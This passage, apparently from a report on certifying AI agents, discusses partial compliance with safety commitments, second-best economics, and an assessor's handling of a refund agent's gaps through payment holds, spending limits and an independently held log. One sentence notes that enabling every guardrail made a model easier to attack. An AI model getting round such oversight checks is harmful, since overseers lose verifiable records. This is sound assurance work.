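The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company can sign some without signing the others. In 2025, the AI company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission noted that xAI would have to show by other adequate means that it met its legal duties on transparency and copyright. Signing one chapter is therefore a clear and limited commitment, but describing the company simply as a signatory would obscure that limit.

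No such law backs a developer's voluntary promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Unlike all five responses to a gap, this changed the condition itself. A condition that a developer can remove when it becomes burdensome can't support a certificate, even if the developer made the promise sincerely.

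A serious argument for such a change is that if one careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones may end up with the most capable systems. Whether this would happen with AI depends on how competitors and governments respond. Economics has a similar argument, that meeting one condition can do harm while another remains unmet.

### Whether meeting more conditions always helps

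In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for full efficiency, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. For example, breaking up a monopoly usually benefits customers by increasing production. But if the monopoly's factories pollute and no law restrains them, the extra production also increases pollution, and the public may be worse off.

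A simple formula shows why. Let x and y measure how fully a system meets two conditions, where 1 means full compliance, and let the value of the result be

W = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² + 2c(x − 1)(y − 1)

The number c, between −1 and 1, describes how the conditions interact. The best result is zero, when x and y are both 1. Now suppose x is stuck at 0. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives −2(y − 1) − 2c = 0, so the best available y is 1 − c.

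| Interaction (c) | Best y when x = 0 | W at the best y | W if y = 1 | W if y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.36 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| −0.8 | 1.8 | −0.36 | −1 | −3.6 |

In the top row, the second condition helps only if the first is met, and when the first is unmet, full compliance with the second is worse than none. In the middle row, the conditions don't interact, so a gap in one is no reason to neglect the other. In the bottom row, the conditions can replace each other, and the best response to a gap in one is to exceed the usual requirement for the other. This supports the PCI DSS rule that a compensating control must go beyond what the standard already demands.

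The refund agent could easily fall into the top row. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refund requests end with the reply "request received", and ten of these payments went through while ten failed. The average refund is $60, and each customer who doesn't receive one costs the retailer $15 in staff time. A scheme might require the agent to retry unfinished payments and to confirm whether the money has moved.

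| | The agent can confirm payments | The agent can't confirm payments |
|---|---|---|
| It retries | $0 | $600 |
| It doesn't retry | $150 | $150 |

Retrying saves $150 if the agent can confirm payments, but raises the cost by $450 if it can't, because it then pays ten customers twice. An agent that meets neither condition is therefore cheaper to run than one that meets only the retry condition. In *NRT-Bench*, switching on every guardrail made one model easier to attack, which suggests that such interactions also occur in practice.

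Lipsey and Lancaster's result means that we can't assume a system meeting nine conditions out of ten is better than one meeting eight, but it doesn't imply that partial compliance is usually harmful. Many safeguards can't ordinarily do harm. An outside copy of the payment records, for example, is useful whether or not the retailer can recall a refund. An assessor can look for the dangerous cases by asking whether each condition the agent meets could increase the harm while another remains unmet.

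### The decision on the refund agent

The assessor can now work through both gaps with the same questions, in this order:

1. Could the harm be unlimited while the gap is open? If so, refuse.
2. Does the gap remove the evidence for other claims in the certificate? If so, refuse until the applicant closes it.
3. Does a substitute already work against each harm, without relying on a safeguard that the scheme requires anyway?
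4. If some harm remains, would a narrower permission make it acceptable?
5. Can the rest wait for a deadline, after which the certificate expires automatically?
6. Do the agent's other safeguards still help while the gap is open?

**Recall.** The harm is money lost through wrong refunds. The $5,000 daily limit caps that harm each day, and the gap doesn't affect the assessor's evidence, so neither of the first two questions requires refusal. The daily limit can't also serve as the substitute, because the agent needs it to meet the condition on bounding. The retailer therefore adds a 24-hour hold on every refund and a limit of $10,000 in refunds over any seven days.

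If someone detects a fault d days after the first wrong request, and the retailer holds each refund for h days, the loss is at most

loss = daily limit × (d − h), or zero if d is no greater than h

With a one-day hold, a fault detected within a day costs the retailer nothing, and one detected after three days costs up to $10,000, the most the retailer can afford. Without the hold, the retailer would have had only two days to detect a fault before the loss could exceed that amount.

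The sixth question reveals a weakness in this plan. If the retailer looks for faults only in the bank's list, the hold delays detection by a day, because each wrong refund appears on that list a day later. The hold then saves nothing unless the retailer also checks the held requests.

The check must also catch the database fault that an ordinary review would miss. The retailer can compare the card in each held request with the payment company's record of the original purchase, which doesn't depend on the order database. If the payment company can't provide that record, the assessor should rely on the seven-day limit alone for this fault. The retailer would then have to show that it could detect the fault within a week, perhaps from customers' complaints.

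If these safeguards work, the assessor can accept that nobody can recall a refund after payment, but the certificate should state this limit. It should cover the agent's emails only if the mail server restricts their content and recipients.

**The log.** This gap fails the second question, because the assessor would have to rely on the retailer's account of what the agent did and why. Smaller refunds wouldn't supply the missing evidence, and the bank's list would cover only payments.

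A deadline is also the wrong response, because for those 180 days the certifier would be vouching for records that no outsider could check. CMMC's list of requirements that nobody may defer includes the system security plan, which assessors need to judge everything else. An independently held log has a similar role here, so the retailer has to provide it before receiving any certificate.

The repair is fairly easy. Every evening, the retailer sends the day's log entries to a party it doesn't control, and the bank sends its payment list to the same party. If privacy law or customers' expectations make a full copy unsuitable, the retailer can send only the latest fingerprint and produce entries on request. That exposes less personal data, but the retailer could claim to have lost an awkward entry. The assessor should therefore treat any entry the retailer can't produce as a failed check.

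The assessor can't use an outside copy to check entries made before the copying began, just as a company can't use a compensating control under PCI DSS to make up for a task it missed in the past. The assessor should therefore let the arrangement run for 30 days, during which the agent would pay about 2,000 refunds. If every one matches the bank's list, the assessor can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of refunds go missing from the log, provided the month was typical. The retailer would also have to explain the 22 payments missing from last quarter's log.

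| Gap | Decision | Before the certificate | After the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | Accept a substitute | The assessor tests the 24-hour hold, the check on held requests and the seven-day limit | The certificate lapses if the retailer removes any of them |
| Only the retailer holds the log | Refuse for now | An outside party receives the log for 30 days and matches it with the bank's list | The agent's limit falls if the copies stop |

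The last entry in the table applies Shajari's idea of tying authority to evidence. If the outside party receives no copy one evening, the payment server lowers the daily limit from $5,000 to $500, and the retailer can't raise it again until the missing entries arrive. After three missed evenings, the certificate lapses automatically.
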